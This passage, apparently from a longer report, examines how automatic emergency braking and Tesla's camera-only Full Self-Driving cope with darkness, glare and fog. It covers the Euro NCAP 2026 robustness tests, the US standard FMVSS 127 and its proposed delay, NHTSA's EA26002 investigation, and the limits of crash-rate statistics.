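Carmakers have had four years to improve since these results. For 2026, IIHS made the pedestrian requirements stricter for Top Safety Pick+, the higher of its two awards, and 45 vehicles had earned it by the time of the announcement. The award combines many tests, so this number does not measure braking in the dark. In the US government's preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB systems still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

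### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, changed its crash-avoidance tests in 2026, partly because a car that scores well by day may do much worse at night. In the basic tests, the manufacturer predicts its car's result for each combination of precise speeds and positions, and testers check a random selection. New "robustness layers" then vary the conditions. Some make detection harder with darkness (1 lux), glare, rain, fog or dirt. Others slightly change the target's speed or heading, or replace the driving robot with a human driver, to check that the software still reacts properly.

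In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how some of these layers affect the sensors. They fitted a saloon with one camera and one long-range radar, both of the kind used in production cars, and drove it towards car targets on a test track. Satellite positioning gave the target's true location to within 2 centimetres. For each 10-metre band of distance, the team calculated how often each sensor reported the target near its true position.

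Darkness had the largest effect of any layer tested. The camera detected the target less often at night and made larger errors in estimating its distance and speed, while the radar performed about as well as by day. Changing the target's heading had smaller effects. The camera missed more targets between 100 and 150 metres away, and the radar misjudged their sideways position.

The results are consistent with the physics of the two sensors, but they come from only one unit of each. The targets were cars, which return a much stronger radar echo than pedestrians. Perez and colleagues also recorded each sensor separately, so the study does not measure how well a car that combines them would brake.

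They conclude that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting control software instead of fitting more accurate sensors. This is plausible for small changes in speed or heading, but harder to reconcile with the camera's large losses in the dark, unless the car relies on its radar at night.

The study leaves out rain, fog and dirt, which Euro NCAP assesses mostly through drives on public roads. These drives include real weather, but nobody controls how thick the fog is, so two cars with the same result may have faced different conditions.

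### The US braking standard

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 will require AEB to work in the dark. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the rule, requires AEB to operate for pedestrians at speeds between about 6 and 45 mph, and the car must avoid the dummy in every test. The dark tests are run at 0.2 lux or less, a fifth of Euro NCAP's level, with low beams and high beams tested separately. From 45 mph, the car in the stopping-distance example needs about 40 metres to stop, slightly farther than the weakest low beams reach.

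The rule does not specify which sensors a car must have. It includes a test for false alarms, in which the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks and must not brake sharply. The plate is particularly hard for radar because metal reflects it strongly. A manufacturer therefore can't pass by making the system brake for every echo.

The two test programmes cover different conditions.

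| Condition | Euro NCAP 2026 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 1 lux | 0.2 lux or less, pedestrian tests only |
| Glare | Sun and headlights | No tests towards a low sun |
| Rain and fog | Mostly public-road drives | No tests |
| Dirty sensors | Mostly public-road drives | No braking tests, but the car must warn the driver |

The rule gives most carmakers until September 1, 2029 to comply. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite that title, the extension is only a proposal, with 60 days for public comment, so 2029 remained the legal deadline in early December 2026. A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

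NHTSA says it granted the delay mainly because the technology has progressed less than it expected, citing 2025 models' weak results in low light. It has also asked for data on the danger of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The group pointed out that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

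The test results suggest that many current cars would fail, which is a reason both to allow more time and to want the rule. But a deadline three years away already allowed time for improvement, and the proposal would allow cars that fail the night tests to be sold for another two years.

NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its car-rating programme with 2026 models but postponed the change by one model year (Federal Register, 2025).

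### Responding to a failed sensor

A car can respond to a failing sensor in four stages: detect the problem, warn the driver, restrict what the system does, and stop safely. FMVSS 127 covers the first two. AEB must check continuously for malfunctions and turn on a warning light if it finds one. Malfunctions include any loss of performance caused solely by an obstructed sensor. The light must also come on if the system has reduced its own performance below what the standard requires. The November proposal would add a procedure to verify that the system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver.

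A muddy lens clearly counts as an obstruction, but glare and fog are harder to classify because the camera is intact and nothing covers it. The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics, such as a dead camera. A separate international standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the conditions exceed what the system can handle.

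Restricting the system usually means making it drive more slowly or preventing it from switching on. If fog limits how far the car in the stopping-distance example can detect obstacles to 30 metres, it should drive no faster than about 38 mph. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside the United States apply to automated lane-keeping systems, requires manufacturers to have a strategy for detecting conditions that shorten the sensors' range and compensating for them, for instance by slowing the car or handing control back to the driver.

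The level of automation determines who is responsible for the last stage. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines Levels 0 to 5. At Level 2, the driver supervises throughout and has to take over when the system fails. At Level 3, the system can ask a driver who was not watching the road to take over. At Level 4, the car has to reach a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, without human help.

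Under Regulation 157, the system asks the driver to take over and normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins an emergency stop, though it can begin at once after a severe failure. At 130 km/h (81 mph), the car travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds, then another 163 metres if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It therefore has to steer and watch for obstacles for about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre with whatever sensors still work. A detector like BEVFusion, which finds almost nothing without LiDAR, could not do this after a LiDAR failure unless the car had a separate backup.

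Stopping can be dangerous too. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so it is unknown whether a sensor problem caused either stop.

### The Tesla investigation

The most relevant US investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone and requires driver supervision. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which can lead to a recall. The summary opening that analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles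 and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA also planned to examine six more incidents that might be related.

The investigation covers poor visibility, but not ordinary darkness. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on July 2, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as glare, fog and airborne dust. A footnote adds that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain. This is a workable legal definition, though low beams clear darkness only for a limited distance.

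NHTSA is investigating whether FSD fails to detect that its cameras are degraded and to warn the driver properly. This alleged defect is also narrower than a lack of radar. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, with missing or late alerts. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

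Based on FHWA's estimate of stopping distance, the average driver at 50 mph needs an alert at least 3.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. An alert one second before impact would come too late even for a driver who was watching the road.

Tesla began to change its degradation detection on June 28, 2024, one day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In its letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

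NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation describes Tesla's proposed solution to glare. In April 2025, Tesla stated that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The public documents do not explain the method. If it means using raw sensor readings, it could preserve faint detail but not restore saturated pixels. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and a list of the cars with this feature.

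The regulator also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". It wrote that the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, and its title could refer to a test result, a proposal or one engineer's opinion.

Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to reply. NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation by December 5.

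### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla removed radar from new Model 3 and Model Y cars in 2021. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has argued publicly that conflicting sensor readings confuse the system, and that this ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article generated by AI from public information, adds that Tesla built a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, then dropped it because it made the combined signal noisier.

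When sensors disagree, a rule that reduces missed obstacles can increase false alarms. Suppose that, in fog, a camera misses 20% of stopped lorries and a radar misses 10%, and that the misses are independent. Suppose also that the camera raises one false alarm every 10,000 miles and the radar raises three. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a lorry misses only 2% of them, but it brakes for no reason four times every 10,000 miles. A car that brakes only when both sensors report a lorry avoids almost all false alarms but misses 28% of the lorries, more than either sensor would miss alone.

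Good fusion can avoid that choice by adjusting to the conditions, for example by giving the radar more weight in fog. But in some of the segmentation tests, adding a sensor lowered the score. Tesla's argument is therefore stronger against a poorly designed fusion system, or a radar with many false echoes, than against adding a second sensor in general.

Some reported evidence also suggests that Musk's objection was to the radars then available. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article on the website Electrek, reports that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. It also reports that he later wrote in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. These are second-hand accounts of internal discussions, so they deserve less weight than NHTSA's documents.

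Companies that fit several types of sensor argue that the sensors compensate for each other's weaknesses. Waymo's driverless taxis carry cameras, LiDAR and radar, and many Chinese carmakers now add LiDAR to private cars. Cameras are often sufficient on a clear day, so the case for adding other sensors rests on rare conditions. 试驾备忘录 reports that a technical expert at one LiDAR maker considers such conditions rare for the industry as a whole but decisive for a driver who meets them. The argument may be right, though the company has an obvious commercial interest in it.

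A second sensor also helps with the central problem in EA26002, which is that a camera-only car has to work out from a degraded image that the image is degraded. If glare hides a lorry, the image may look like an empty road. If a radar detects something there, its disagreement with the camera, which Tesla treats as confusion, gives the car a reason to slow down or alert the driver, even if the radar cannot tell what the object is.

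This benefit depends on the second sensor still working in the same conditions. Radar should work well in glare, fog and dust. LiDAR works in glare if the sun does not shine directly into its receiver, but fog and dust impair both it and the cameras, so a car with only cameras and LiDAR is less well protected than it seems.

### What the crash reports leave out

The nine crashes are good evidence that FSD can fail in glare, fog and dust without warning the driver in time. They do not show how often this happens, because the reports do not include how many miles FSD drove in those conditions.

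Suppose similar cars with radar have 0.5 crashes per million miles in poor visibility. Nine crashes would give FSD a rate of 1.5 per million, three times as high, if it had driven 6 million such miles, but only 0.15, less than a third as high, if it had driven 60 million. Dividing nine by 3.2 million vehicles does not give a useful crash rate, because many of those cars may have used FSD rarely, or never in fog.

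NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage from July 2024 onward, broken down by vehicle model and driving mode. The agency could use these figures to calculate an overall crash rate for FSD over that period, but not a rate for fog or glare, because it did not ask for mileage by weather or visibility.

The count of nine is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. Even with perfect records, a count this small would partly reflect chance. If crashes happen independently, a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same mileage.

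Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further deaths in crashes where driver assistance was reported as engaged. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and redactions in the public versions of such crash reports can remove details that outside analysts need to judge its role.

Crash reports also omit successes, such as when FSD detects fog, alerts the driver and hands over control safely, so they cannot show what share of dangerous conditions the system recognises. In its letter, NHTSA asks for figures that might show this, including how often the software correctly detected poor visibility, missed it or raised a false alarm.

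To find out whether radar or LiDAR would have prevented crashes, researchers would need a comparison group of cars that have those sensors and drive in similar conditions. EA26002 covers only Teslas. The IIHS research on AEB compared cars with and without the system, although newer cars with AEB may also have better headlights or more careful owners.

Even an otherwise fair comparison of crash rates could mislead if drivers behave differently. If Tesla owners switch FSD off in thick fog, the system drives mostly in light fog and its crash rate looks better than it should. Drivers who trust FSD too much could also raise its crash rate above what the cameras alone would cause. Comparing Teslas built before and after the removal of radar would control for brand but not for software, which Tesla has updated many times since 2021 in both older and newer cars.
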